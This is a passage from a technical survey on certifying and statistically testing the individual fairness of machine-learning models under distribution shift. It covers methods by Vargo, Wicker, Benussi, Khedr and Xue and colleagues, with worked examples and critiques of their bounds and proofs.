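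The proof shows that, for large $N$, the sample very likely contains a record near each person's worst input. A ball of radius $N^{-1/(2d)}$ around that input contains at least a share $\rho/\sqrt N$ of the population, so the chance that none of the $N$ records falls in it is at most about $e^{-\rho\sqrt N}$. This is tiny for large $N$, even after multiplying by the number of people. Replacing the worst input with the nearby observed one changes the loss by at most $L_\ell$ times the radius, and the rest of the first term accounts for the change in transport cost.

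The table gives the first term for a sample of 100,000, with $L_\ell$ and $D$ equal to 1 and a budget of 0.001.

| $d$ | $N^{-1/(2d)}$ | Whole first term | Records needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.24 | 15 | 256 times as many |
| 10 | 0.56 | 36 | about a million times as many |

Both error terms are too large to be informative. The proof is somewhat loose, because a smaller ball would still contain a record with high probability. With $\rho=1$, a radius of $(2\ln N/N)^{1/d}$ is enough, or 0.12 for $d=4$ and 0.43 for $d=10$. The bound is still far above 1 with these smaller radii.

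Vargo and colleagues' own assumption implies that $d$ grows with the number of *non-sensitive* directions. A ball in the fair metric is unlimited along the sensitive directions and narrow along all the others, so the share of people inside it shrinks as non-sensitive directions are added. This conflicts with their suggestion that $d$ may be much smaller than the number of features because the fair metric confines the search to the few directions linked to sensitive attributes. Ignoring three directions out of forty leaves 37, and at $d=37$ the rate for 100,000 people is 0.86.

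The theorem also assumes a Lipschitz loss, which trees do not have. For a tree, the sample must contain someone in the same region as the worst input, because a person who is only near that input may be on the other side of a split. If a region holds one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of including no one from it, even though thousands of people in the sample may be close to it.

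An auditor can easily reduce these omissions, since the dual works with any finite list of candidate inputs. Adding copies of each record with sex and race changed would quadruple the list for the Adult data and require about eight billion comparisons per multiplier. The result would still be a lower bound on $R(\varepsilon)$, but it would include every change used in a correspondence study of sex and race.

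The worst case can be computed exactly for a single tree. Each leaf is a box in the input space with a constant output, so the auditor can compute the shortest fair distance from each person to each box, then take the leaf with the highest loss minus penalty for that person. With 1,000 leaves and the full Adult data, this takes about 45 million small convex problems. In a boosted model, the regions are intersections of leaves from different trees, and 100 trees with eight leaves each could produce up to $8^{100}$ regions.

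#### Results on credit, income and reoffending

Vargo and colleagues trained boosted trees against the restricted worst case on three datasets. The German data classify 1,000 people as good or bad credit risks, with age as the sensitive attribute. The Adult data concern income, and the COMPAS data record whether criminal defendants reoffended within two years. For each dataset, the researchers changed either a sensitive attribute or a field linked to one, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. All figures are percentages averaged over ten splits of the data.

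| Data and measure | Ordinary boosted trees | Sensitive directions removed | Vargo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, balanced accuracy | 72.3 | 69.8 | 71.5 |
| German, same answer when sex and marital status change | 92.0 | 96.0 | 97.4 |
| Adult, balanced accuracy | 84.4 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| Adult, same answer for husband and wife | 94.2 | 88.1 | 94.4 |
| Adult, same answer for all sexes and races | 91.3 | 100 | 95.7 |
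| COMPAS, accuracy | 67.7 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| COMPAS, same answer for both sexes | 94.4 | 87.4 | 100 |
| COMPAS, same answer for both races | 98.1 | 100 | 100 |

Fair training lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 2.9 points. It raised consistency on every measure, though by only 0.2 points for husbands and wives. Removing the sensitive directions beforehand lowered consistency on two measures, including a six-point drop for husbands and wives. On the Adult data, the fair trees were 2.6 points more accurate than Yurochkin and colleagues' fair network and slightly more consistent for husbands and wives, but less consistent across sexes and races.

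The main results do not include the certificate's value for any of these models, but the consistency figures show what it could miss. For 4.3 per cent of people in the Adult test records, the fair trees' prediction changed for some combination of sex and race. A copy of a record with only sex, race or both altered is at distance zero from the original, but the restricted search can use it only if someone in the sample has the same features as the copy.

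### Smoothing a model to make it certifiable

Randomised smoothing instead changes the model's output. It adds random noise to a person's features many times, runs the model on each noisy version, and averages the results. The average varies slowly even if the original model jumps, so the method works for trees and ReLU networks. If the outputs are between 0 and 1 and the noise in each feature is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the averaged output changes by at most $0.4/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and its gradient by at most $0.49/\sigma^2$. These are the Lipschitz and smoothness constants, which are hard to obtain for an ordinary network.

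*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) combines this method with a Wasserstein distance that measures how much an attacker rearranges the brightness of the pixels within one image. Its certificate concerns that single image, not a population of people, so it cannot replace a bound over the fair Wasserstein ball.

Ordinary noise does not suit a fair metric either, because the averaged output still depends on a person's sensitive coordinates. The auditor can remove this dependence by replacing those coordinates with random draws from one fixed distribution and adding normal noise only to the others. The averaged output is then the same for any two people at distance zero. With the absolute loss, its fairness gap is at most $(0.4/\sigma)\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is 0.025 for $\sigma=0.5$ and a budget of $\varepsilon=0.001$.

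An employer could wrap a purchased model this way without retraining it. But the certificate would cover only the wrapped model, and the noise would probably make its predictions less accurate. The employer would also have to estimate each average from a finite number of runs and allow for the sampling error.

### General Wasserstein bounds for neural networks

Researchers on adversarial examples have been looking for tighter bounds on the worst case over a Wasserstein ball, without fairness in mind. Le and colleagues bound it from both sides. They also forbid changes of label, but their transport cost is the distance itself, not its square. For a ReLU network with the usual logarithmic loss, they prove that

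$$\text{average loss}+l\,\varepsilon\ \le\ R(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \text{average loss}+L_{\max}\,\varepsilon.$$

A ReLU network divides the input space into cells and is linear within each one. The upper constant $L_{\max}$ comes from the steepest of these linear pieces. The lower constant $l$ is the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can rise relative to the right label's along a direction that never leaves one cell. When the steepest piece lies in such a cell and its steepest direction never leaves it, the constants are equal and the bounds are exact. Le and colleagues show an example with two inputs and eight hidden units.

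The Lipschitz constant alone can overstate the worst-case risk. In one example, a loss has slope 1 for inputs between $-1$ and 1 and slope ½ further out, and the only data point is at 2. The Lipschitz constant is 1, but the worst-case risk rises by only half the budget, because the loss is lower near zero and the auditor gains nothing by moving the point there.

Finding the steepest piece exactly can require checking every pattern of active and inactive units, and a network with 100 units may have $2^{100}$ patterns. For transformers, the type of network behind large language models, Le and colleagues give an upper bound on the constant that takes less computation. The bound grows as $n^{H/2}$ for inputs of size $n$ and a network of $H$ layers. With $n=100$ and 12 layers, that factor is $10^{12}$.

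Neither bound carries over unchanged to a squared fair metric. The lower bound relies on moving a tiny share $w$ of the population a very long way. If the transport cost is proportional to distance, a budget of $\varepsilon$ can move this share a distance of $\varepsilon/w$, which raises the average loss by about $l\varepsilon$ however small $w$ is. If the cost is the squared distance, the share can move only $\sqrt{\varepsilon/w}$, and the loss rises by about $l\sqrt{\varepsilon w}$, which goes to zero as $w$ does. The upper bound has a squared version, $L_\ell\sqrt\varepsilon$, but it uses the Lipschitz constant of the loss under the fair metric, which is infinite unless the loss is the same for any two people who differ only in the sensitive directions.

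Anderson (2023) computes exact worst-case attacks on ReLU networks written in min-max form, a minimum of maxima of linear functions. The method turns the search into a convex problem over probability distributions, for any convex set of allowed inputs that meets some mild conditions. The inputs within a given fair distance of a person form a convex set, so the method could use a fair metric if the auditor also limits the sensitive coordinates to a plausible range. The guarantee would then cover one person at a time. The NP-hardness of the search suggests that the min-max form may be enormous for some networks.

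Le and colleagues' attack is easier to adapt than their bounds. It estimates each image's distance to the nearest change of label, then uses the budget on the images with the shortest distances, moving only part of an image's weight where necessary. The auditor treated Ana and Ben the same way. This approach works well when the cap applies to the average distance. For the classifier with 93.7 per cent accuracy, a standard set of attacks reduces accuracy to 73.7 per cent when the cap applies to each image, while Le and colleagues' attack reduces it to 32.9 per cent when the same cap applies to the average.

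If the squared fair metric replaced their distance, the attack would give a lower bound on $R(\varepsilon)$, because the search may miss the nearest counterpart. The same arithmetic gives a sound upper bound if the auditor can prove, for each person, that no misclassified counterpart lies within a certain distance. Suppose the proven squared distances for the ten people are half the true ones, so 0.05 for Ana, 0.1 for Ben, 0.2 for Cleo and at least 5 for the others. A budget of 0.02 is then enough to move all of Ana's and Ben's weight and a quarter of Cleo's, and the bound is 0.425 instead of 0.35. Interval methods, which track the range of possible values through a network layer by layer, can prove such distances.

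## Sound upper bounds for neural networks

Interval methods bound a network's output over a whole region of inputs, so they cannot overlook the worst input as a gradient search can. Wicker and colleagues used them in 2023 to compute the first certificates of distributional individual fairness. Earlier certificates bound a loss, whereas theirs bounds differences in output. For a person with features $x$, the local violation is the largest difference between her output and that of anyone comparable:

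$$v_s(x)=\max\{\,|h(x)-h(x')| : d_x(x,x')\le s\,\}.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity threshold. A model passes with bound $v$ if the average of $v_s(x)$ is at most $v$ in every population within a Wasserstein distance $\gamma$ of the sample. Wicker and colleagues write $\delta$ for $s$ and $\epsilon$ for $v$. Their distance takes a $p$-th root, so with the squared fair metric, where $p=2$, the transport budget is $\varepsilon=\gamma^2$. For example, a shift radius of $\gamma=0.1$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=0.01$.

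The definition doesn't use true outcomes, so the auditor can include people whose outcomes are not yet known, such as rejected loan applicants, and doesn't have to forbid changes to outcomes. A model that makes the same mistake about all comparable people has a violation of zero. The two kinds of certificate are still related if the loss is the absolute difference between a predicted probability and the outcome. Replacing someone with a comparable person who has the same outcome then changes the loss by at most $v_s(x)$, so the average violation at $\gamma=0$ also bounds the fairness gap when each person may move a distance of at most $s$.

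### Enclosing comparable people in a box

The people comparable to $x$ lie in an ellipsoid, but interval arithmetic needs a separate range for each feature. Wicker and colleagues therefore use the smallest box that contains the ellipsoid. If the metric is $d_x(x,x')^2=(x-x')^\top S^{-1}(x-x')$, the box extends from $x_j-s\sqrt{S_{jj}}$ to $x_j+s\sqrt{S_{jj}}$ along feature $j$.

The formula requires an invertible $S$, but Wicker and colleagues' appendix sets $S=I-P$, where $P$ projects onto the sensitive directions, and this matrix has no inverse. Using its diagonal anyway gives a box with the wrong shape. If sex is a sensitive axis, the corresponding entry of $S$ is zero, so the box has no width along that axis and contains nobody of the other sex, although the fair metric allows unlimited movement there. By the formulas in the paper, no box extends further than $s$ from the person along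 any axis, so the certified values do not cover comparable people who lie further away along a sensitive direction.

An auditor can fix this by giving the sensitive directions a small weight $\eta$, as in the repair of the Lipschitz assumption. Then $S=I-P+P/\eta$. With $s=0.05$ and $\eta=0.001$, the box extends 1.58 in each direction along the sex axis, enough to cover a change from 0 to 1. The fix also widens the box along other features that contribute slightly to a sensitive direction. If $P_{jj}=0.1$ for such a feature, the box extends 0.50 along it instead of about 0.05.

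### Two neurons

Interval arithmetic takes a range for each input and computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. Let $\mu$ be the vector of midpoints of the ranges entering a layer and $\rho$ the vector of their half-widths. For a layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, the new midpoints are $W\mu+b$ and the new half-widths are $|W|\rho$, where $|W|$ is $W$ with each weight replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

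Take a network with two hidden neurons whose output is a probability of approval:

$$h(x)=\tfrac14\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

Both features have full weight in the metric, so the box has the same half-width $r$ in each direction. Eva has features (0.5, 0.7), and her probability of approval is 0.30. The table shows how two boxes around her pass through the network.

| Quantity | $r=0.05$ | $r=0.20$ |
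|---|---|---|
| $x_1+x_2$ | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| $x_1-x_2$ | −0.3 to −0.1 | −0.6 to 0.2 |
| Output of first neuron | 1.1 to 1.3 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Output of second neuron | 0 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Bounds on approval probability | 0.275 to 0.325 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| True range over the box | 0.275 to 0.325 | 0.20 to 0.40 |

The bounds are exact for the small box. For the large box, the upper bound is too high. The first neuron peaks when $x_2$ is high and the second when $x_2$ is low, so no input maximizes both, but interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately and so includes the case where both peak.

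Wicker and colleagues certify the width of the output range, which is 0.05 for the small box. Eva's true violation at $s=0.05$ is only about 0.018. About three quarters of the excess arises because the width is the difference between the two ends of the range, while the definition uses the difference between each end and Eva's own output of 0.30. The rest comes from the corners of the box, which are further from Eva than $s$. Corners matter more as the number of features grows, because a ball fills 79 per cent of its enclosing box in two dimensions and about 0.25 per cent in ten.

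### Covering people who have moved

The certificate must also cover populations that differ from the sample. If a transport plan moves Eva a distance $g$ in the fair metric to a new input, anyone comparable to that input is at most $s+g$ from Eva, by the triangle inequality. The new input and everyone comparable to it therefore lie in the box of radius $s+g$ around her, and no two outputs from that box differ by more than its output width. The method needs this full width, rather than the distance from Eva's own output, because neither of the two inputs being compared has to be Eva's.

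Let $w_i(r)$ be the output width that interval arithmetic gives for the box of radius $r$ around person $i$. Wicker and colleagues then choose the shifts $g_i$ that maximise the average width:

$$\max_{g_1,\dots,g_N\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i(s+g_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_i^p\le\gamma^p.$$

This replaces a search over the features of $N$ people with a search over $N$ numbers.

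Wicker and colleagues also compute a lower bound by gradient search. They look for shifts within the limit and, for each shifted person, a counterpart with a very different output. If the two people are comparable, the violation is at least as large as the difference between their outputs. However, the search covers the whole box, whose corners are not comparable to the person at the centre. In Eva's small box, it would return 0.025, which exceeds the true violation of 0.018. To get a valid lower bound, the auditor has to keep the search inside the ellipsoid.

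### Gaps in the allocation argument

The maximisation moves each person to a single input, but a worst-case population may split one person between two. Wicker and colleagues' first proof in the appendix assumes that the shifted population consists of $N$ points of equal weight. A second proof, meant to cover all populations, bounds the Wasserstein distance from above in terms of the furthest move from each record. The certificate instead requires that a small Wasserstein distance rule out long moves. This is false, because a tiny share of the population can move very far while adding little to the Wasserstein distance. The resulting error is small, because adding $1/N$ to the maximum without splitting covers any split, as it does for losses between 0 and 1.

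Solving the allocation problem is harder. Only the global maximum gives a valid bound, since a search that stops at any other allocation may miss a worse one. Wicker and colleagues argue that the problem is quasi-convex because each $w_i$ is an increasing function, and cite convergence results for such problems. For maximisation, the useful property is quasiconcavity, which means that the allocations with at least a given value form a convex set. Every increasing function of one variable is quasiconcave, but a sum of such functions need not be.

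Suppose the sample consists of Eva and Finn, whose features are (0.5, 0.62). Interval arithmetic gives

$$w_{\text{Eva}}(r)=r+\max(0,\,r-0.10),\qquad w_{\text{Finn}}(r)=r+\max(0,\,r-0.06)$$

for boxes of moderate size. Let $s=0.05$, $p=1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, so the two shifts may add up to 0.10.

| Eva's shift | Finn's shift | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.120 |
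| 0 | 0.10 | 0.145 |

The first and last allocations reach 0.125 but their midpoint does not, so the function is not quasiconcave. A solver that starts by giving the whole shift to Eva stays there, because transferring a small amount to Finn loses twice as much on her side as it gains on his. The solver therefore returns 0.125, although the maximum is 0.145.

Wicker and colleagues compared their solver with a numerical optimum for 50 people, using five training methods on three datasets. In six of the 15 cases the solver's value was lower, by up to 0.033, when typical values were around 0.3. Any shortfall below the maximum invalidates a certificate's proof, although they consider errors of this size acceptable. In the other nine cases the solver's value was higher, by up to 0.113, which suggests that the numerical method had not found the optimum either. The reported numbers may still exceed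 the true worst case, since the intervals are usually wider than necessary, but the paper does not prove this.

### A dual bound avoids both gaps

The proof that every multiplier gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk works here too. Fix a multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ and define, for each person,

$$\psi_\lambda(x_i)=\max_{g\ge0}\{\,w_i(s+g)-\lambda g^p\,\}.$$

If a plan moves some of person $i$'s weight a distance $g$, the violation at the new input is at most $w_i(s+g)$, which is at most $\psi_\lambda(x_i)+\lambda g^p$. Averaging over the plan shows that the average violation in any population within $\gamma$ of the sample is at most

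$$\lambda\gamma^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\psi_\lambda(x_i).$$

The plan may split a person's weight in any way, and each maximisation involves a single number $g$, so no allocation problem remains. For Eva and Finn with $\lambda=2$, both maxima occur at $g=0$ and equal 0.05, so the bound is $2\times0.05+0.05=0.15$. The bound has to exceed the best whole-person value of 0.145, because moving half of Finn's weight a distance of 0.2 uses the same total shift and gives 0.1475.

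A grid is enough to make each search sound. Between neighbouring grid points $g_k$ and $g_{k+1}$, the expression cannot exceed $w_i(s+g_{k+1})-\lambda g_k^p$, because a larger box never has a smaller output width. The auditor can stop once $\lambda g^p$ reaches 1, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. With $\lambda=2$ and $p=1$, 200 steps of 0.0025 cover the range and add at most 0.005 to the bound. For 1,000 people this takes about 200,000 interval calculations, and the auditor can reuse the stored widths for other values of $\lambda$.

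### Results on census data

Wicker and colleagues tested their method on Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks built from US census data for 2015 to 2021. The tasks are to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Income), has a job (Employ) or has health insurance (Coverage), with gender as the protected attribute. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and ran the certification on 1,000 people from the test set, with $s=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

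They compared five ways of training:

- Unawareness drops the sensitive feature and otherwise trains as usual.
- SenSR is the method of Yurochkin and colleagues.
- F-IBP penalises the average interval width without any shift.
- L-DIF penalises the lower bound from gradient search, with a shift.
- U-DIF penalises the upper bound, with a shift.

The table gives Wicker and colleagues' results for Income and the certified violations for the other two tasks. The observed column gives the largest average width across real populations from other places or years.

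| Training | Income accuracy | No shift | Observed shift | Certified, Income | Certified, Employ | Certified, Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unawareness | 82.0% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| SenSR | 78.2% | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.639 | 0.899 |
| F-IBP | 77.1% | 0.076 | 0.092 | 0.130 | 0.178 | 0.288 |
| L-DIF | 76.3% | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.136 |
| U-DIF | 72.5% | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.042 | 0.067 | 0.071 |

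Penalising interval widths cuts the certified violation on Income by a factor of more than seven but lowers accuracy. U-DIF is 9.5 percentage points less accurate than unawareness on Income, 8.5 on Employ and 4.0 on Coverage. A model with a constant output would have no violation, so a very low figure may just mean that the model ignores most of the information in its inputs. For the U-DIF model on Income, Wicker and colleagues find a difference of 0.094 between men and women in equalised odds. This measure is based on error rates and is zero for any constant prediction, so the model's output is not constant.

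SenSR's 0.995 is an upper bound on a violation that is at most 1 for any classifier, so it gives almost no information about whether the model is fair. Interval arithmetic is especially loose for networks that were not trained to have narrow intervals. When a neuron adds up 256 inputs, the method allows all their errors to push the sum in the same direction. If the errors were independent, their sum would typically be about 16 times smaller, and the excess builds up over the layers. F-IBP and U-DIF train directly to reduce these interval widths, so the table partly measures how easy each model is to certify.

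#### Sampling error

To extend the result to the population, Wicker and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. For 1,000 people and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.043.$$

The best certified value on Income is 0.042. The sampling error is about as large, so a guarantee for the population would be about 0.085. Reducing that error to 0.005 takes a sample of around 74,000 people, which is easy to get from Folktables because it holds millions of records.

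Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent values. The allocated maximum is not such an average, because shifting one person leaves less of the shared budget for the others. The dual bound with a fixed multiplier avoids this problem, since each $\psi_\lambda(x_i)$ depends on only one person.

#### Larger networks and larger shifts

The certified violation rises steadily with network size, which Wicker and colleagues attribute to looser bounds and not necessarily to less fair models. For a network with two layers of 16 neurons, the ratio of the upper to the lower bound grows to almost ten as $\gamma$ rises from 0.01 to 0.2. Their slowest training method handled networks of up to 4,096 neurons in under an hour on a laptop.

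In a further test, they trained models on data from California and applied them to other states. They set $\gamma$ to the upper quartile of the Wasserstein distances between pairs of states, which was 0.15 for Employ and 0.4 for Coverage. The lower bound closely followed the worst violation observed in any state. The upper bound was higher but reasonably tight, especially for models trained with a penalty on the shifted violation. Differences between years were smaller than differences between states.

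This comparison is a useful check on the size of the bounds, but the certificate does not cover every shift between states, because a quarter of the distances between them exceed the upper quartile. The "observed" violations are also interval widths computed on each state's data, so the comparison is between two upper bounds and gives little information about how far either is from the true violation.

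### Global verification

A global certificate covers every pair of comparable inputs, so its bound also holds on average in any population, for every $\gamma$ and without sampling error.

In *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022) compute such a bound with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear objective when some variables must be whole numbers. The program contains two copies of the network, one for each input in a pair. Each ReLU has a yes-or-no variable that records whether it is on, so the encoding of the hidden layers is exact. The final sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability, is curved, so they enclose it between piecewise-linear functions. With 32 segments, the error is around 0.00001.

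They also replace the ellipsoid of comparable people with a box, but align it with the metric's axes. If the metric gives a direction zero weight, their program limits movement along it only by the range of possible inputs. It therefore handles the sensitive directions correctly, unlike the formula $s\sqrt{S_{jj}}$ with $S=I-P$.

The solver repeatedly splits the problem into cases and bounds each one with a linear program. This can take exponential time, but the auditor can stop at any point and still have a valid upper bound. The solver's lower bound applies to the enlarged problem, so it proves a violation only if the two inputs it found are truly comparable and the real network gives them the outputs the solver assigned.

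With a three-minute cutoff and a similarity threshold of 0.2, Benussi and colleagues certified average violations on the Adult data of 0.848 for small networks trained by unawareness, 0.063 for those trained with SenSR, and 0.006 for those trained with their own mixed-integer method. They also certified a SenSR network with 100 neurons at 0.042. These networks are smaller than those in the Folktables experiment and use other data, but they show that SenSR can produce models with low violations, which makes it more plausible that the 0.995 comes mainly from a loose bound.

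Certification can handle much larger networks than training can. Training a network with 100 neurons by the mixed-integer method took 9 hours. Benussi and colleagues obtained informative bounds after three minutes for finished networks of up to two layers of 2,048 neurons, though the bounds grew with network size. Wicker and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they write that global methods only scale to a few dozen neurons.

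#### CertiFair

*CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2023) also joins two copies of a network, but checks whether comparable people always get the same yes-or-no decision. Two people are comparable if each feature differs by no more than a set amount. The verifier is complete, meaning that with enough time it either proves the property or finds a pair that violates it. The networks in the main experiments had two layers of 20 or 30 neurons.

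They divide the input space into parts, one for each combination of categorical features such as sex and occupation, and report the share of parts with no violation. On the Adult data, when comparable people may differ only in the sensitive attribute, fair training raised this share from 1.8 to 97.9 per cent and lowered accuracy from 84.6 to 82.3 per cent. Every combination counts equally toward the share, even one that describes nobody.

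Their results also show that local checks can reveal little. One network had no violations near any training record, but a global check certified only 57 per cent of the parts.

The property is very strict when numerical features may also differ slightly. If every numerical feature may vary, a chain of small steps connects any two inputs in the same part. No step may change the decision, so the decision must be the same throughout the part. Khedr and Shoukry report 100 per cent on the Adult data for a property of this kind. If their property lets all the numerical features vary, age and working hours never affect that model's decisions. The same difficulty led Dwork and colleagues to use probabilities instead of yes-or-no outputs.

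### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary networks usually fail the global yes-or-no test. *Correct-By-Construction* cites a study by Biswas and Rajan of 25 classifiers on three tasks, in which a verifier found violations in 19 and could not decide the other six. *FairQuant* (2024) therefore computes the percentage of inputs it can certify as fair and the percentage it can prove unfair.

Fairness-specific tools still scale poorly to large networks. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, which searches for unfair pairs by following the paths that inputs can take through a network. It can prove that no unfair pairs exist only if it explores every path, and larger networks have too many paths for this. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes a similar limit for DeepGemini, an earlier verifier that translates fairness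 into logical formulas. General-purpose solvers keep improving, however. Vidal and Ferry cite analyses in which mixed-integer solvers became between a thousand and a million times faster from the early 2000s to today, through better algorithms and hardware combined.

The clearest recent progress is on global robustness, which requires that any two nearby inputs get similar outputs and so has the same form as global individual fairness. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) verify networks with 500 ReLUs in a wide layer or six layers of 50, and with up to 561 input dimensions. Their version of the property covers only pairs where the network is confident about both inputs. They report that the previous limit for this version was 15 ReLUs.

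Their method follows the *difference* between two inputs through the network, alongside the inputs themselves. The network with two neurons shows why this helps. Let both features range from 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic over all inputs gives outputs from 0 to 1, so the width is useless as a global bound. Now take any two inputs that differ by at most 0.05 in each feature. The sums $x_1+x_2$ differ by at most 0.1, and so do the differences $x_1-x_2$. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most

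$$\tfrac14\times0.1+\tfrac12\times0.1=0.075.$$

The true maximum is 0.05. The bound of 0.075 holds for every such pair and is half the distributional bound of 0.15 for Eva and Finn. The distributional bound is larger because it allows for pairs at opposite ends of the enlarged box, although comparable people are never more than $s$ apart. An auditor could tighten the distributional certificate by tracking differences within each enlarged box.

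*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tracks differences. When the bound is too loose, the method splits the problem according to whether the difference at a chosen neuron is positive or negative, whereas earlier methods split on whether the neuron itself is on or off. It solved more of the 817 test problems, which included image classification and aircraft collision avoidance, than the alternatives tested. The method is sound but incomplete, so it may fail to prove some true properties.

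Both methods assume that the two inputs are close in every feature, but under a fair metric they may be far apart in sensitive features. If sex is coded as 0 or 1, the initial difference along that feature can be 1 instead of 0.05, which increases the bound on the output. Handling each combination of sexes separately would make the difference a known constant, and this approach would be feasible for a few categorical attributes. Continuous sensitive directions, such as those learned from a list of names, would still produce wide ranges.

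## Confidence intervals and hypothesis tests

An auditor can also estimate the fairness gap from a random sample and report a confidence interval, a range computed so that it contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 95 per cent. Like the bound on fresh records, the interval concerns one finished model, so the huge constants in Yurochkin and colleagues' theorem do not arise. However, the gap comes from an optimisation, so the sampling error in its estimate does not always behave like that of an ordinary average.

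### A linear program for a finite list of inputs

Xue and colleagues assume that every record belongs to one of $K$ types, each a combination of features and outcome. Let $f_i$ be the share of records of type $i$, $\ell_i$ the model's loss on that type, and $c_{ij}$ the cost of turning type $i$ into type $j$. If $\Pi_{ij}$ is the share of people who move from type $i$ to type $j$, the fairness gap is

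$$\psi(f)=\max_{\Pi\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j}(\ell_j-\ell_i)\,\Pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\Pi_{ij}=f_i\ \text{for each }i,\qquad\sum_{i,j}c_{ij}\,\Pi_{ij}\le\varepsilon,$$

with no movement between types that have different outcomes. Xue and colleagues call the value for the sample's shares the Fair Transport Hypothesis statistic, or FaiTH.

This is a linear program, so standard software finds the exact maximum. The auditor needs only the model's output for each type and can get it by querying the model. The program for decision trees could move people only to inputs that occur in the data, but this one includes every possible input, so it misses no counterparts. Its size limits its use, because it has $K^2$ variables and twenty yes-or-no features already give about a million combinations.

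### Why the sampling error can be lopsided

In large samples, the error of an ordinary average follows a Gaussian distribution. The error of the FaiTH statistic usually does too, but not where the gap, as a function of the shares, has a corner.

Suppose each of the ten people in the earlier example stands for a tenth of a large population, and the budget is 0.01, just enough to move everyone of Ana's type. Let $a$ be the share of Ana's type in the auditor's sample. If $a$ is above 0.10, the budget runs out before they have all moved, and the gap is exactly 0.10. If $a$ is below 0.10, the rest of the budget goes to people of Ben's type, who each use twice as much of it, and the gap is $0.05+0.5a$. The population has $a=0.10$, so its gap is 0.10. Samples with too few people of Ana's type therefore underestimate the gap, and the rest give the correct value. The errors follow a bell curve with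 every positive value replaced by zero.

Xue and colleagues prove the general result for any finite list of types. In the notation of the dual form,

$$\sqrt N\,\big\{\psi(f_N)-\psi(f_*)\big\}\ \longrightarrow\ \min_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\ \sum_{k=1}^K Z_k\,(\phi_\lambda(z_k)-\ell_k).$$

Here $f_N$ and $f_*$ are the shares in the sample and the population, $\Lambda$ is the set of multipliers that are optimal for the population, and the $Z_k$ are Gaussian errors in the shares. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables, and so Gaussian itself, if only one multiplier is optimal, and the smallest of several such sums if more than one is. In the example, every multiplier from 5 to 10 is optimal, even though the budget constraint is not redundant, since a larger budget would raise the gap. Xue and colleagues are therefore too narrow in writing that several multipliers can be optimal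 only when the constraint is redundant.

The dual form also shows that the sample gap can be biased downward, which favours the model. For each multiplier, the bound on the gap is linear in the shares, so its average over many samples equals its population value. The gap is the minimum of these bounds, and the average of a minimum is never above the minimum of the averages. The sample gap is therefore, on average, no larger than the population gap. In the example with 1,000 people, it is about 0.002 too low on average.

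### How a smaller resample repairs the bootstrap

The limit depends on the unknown population, so the auditor has to estimate it, usually with the bootstrap. The auditor draws $N$ records from the sample with replacement, recomputes the statistic, repeats this many times, and uses the spread of the results to estimate the sampling error.

This estimate can fail at a corner. Suppose $a$ is 0.11 in a sample of 1,000. About 84 per cent of the resamples also have more than 0.10 of Ana's type, and these all give a gap of exactly 0.10, so the bootstrap distribution shows little variation. If $a$ is 0.09, most resamples fall on the sloping side of the corner, and the bootstrap distribution is close to a bell curve. Neither matches the true distribution of errors, so the resulting intervals have no guaranteed error rate. A larger sample does not help, because the sample's distance from the corner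 and the noise in the resamples shrink at the same rate.

The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws fewer records in each resample than the sample contains. Xue and colleagues suggest about $2\sqrt N$, which is 63 for a sample of 1,000. The noise in $a$ across resamples is then about four times the sample's typical distance from the corner, so the resamples fall on both sides of the corner almost as if the sample were exactly at it. With $a=0.11$, about 60 per cent of resamples are above 0.10, compared with 84 per cent with full-size resamples. The auditor multiplies the deviations by $\sqrt m$ to put them on a common scale, then divides by $\sqrt N$ to get the error for the full sample. Xue and colleagues prove that the distribution of the deviations scaled by $\sqrt m$ converges to the correct one if $m$ grows without limit while $m/N$ shrinks to zero. They prove the same for a second method,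 which adds Gaussian noise to the observed shares.

Let $c_q$ be the value below which a share $q$ of the rescaled deviations fall. The 95 per cent interval is

$$\Big[\psi(f_N)-\frac{c_{0.975}}{\sqrt N},\ \ \psi(f_N)-\frac{c_{0.025}}{\sqrt N}\Big].$$

In the example, errors are never positive, so in the limit the interval starts at the sample gap and extends only upwards, which corrects the downward bias. For 1,000 people, it extends by about 0.009.

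### The COMPAS study

Xue and colleagues applied the statistic to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. They trained a model on 70 per cent of the records to predict reoffending, audited it on the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 50 times with new random splits. The loss was 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. Two defendants who differed only in race or sex were at distance zero, and all others were infinitely far apart. (Xue and colleagues describe the results as revealing bias in the commercial COMPAS tool, but the audited models are ones they trained themselves on the COMPAS data.)

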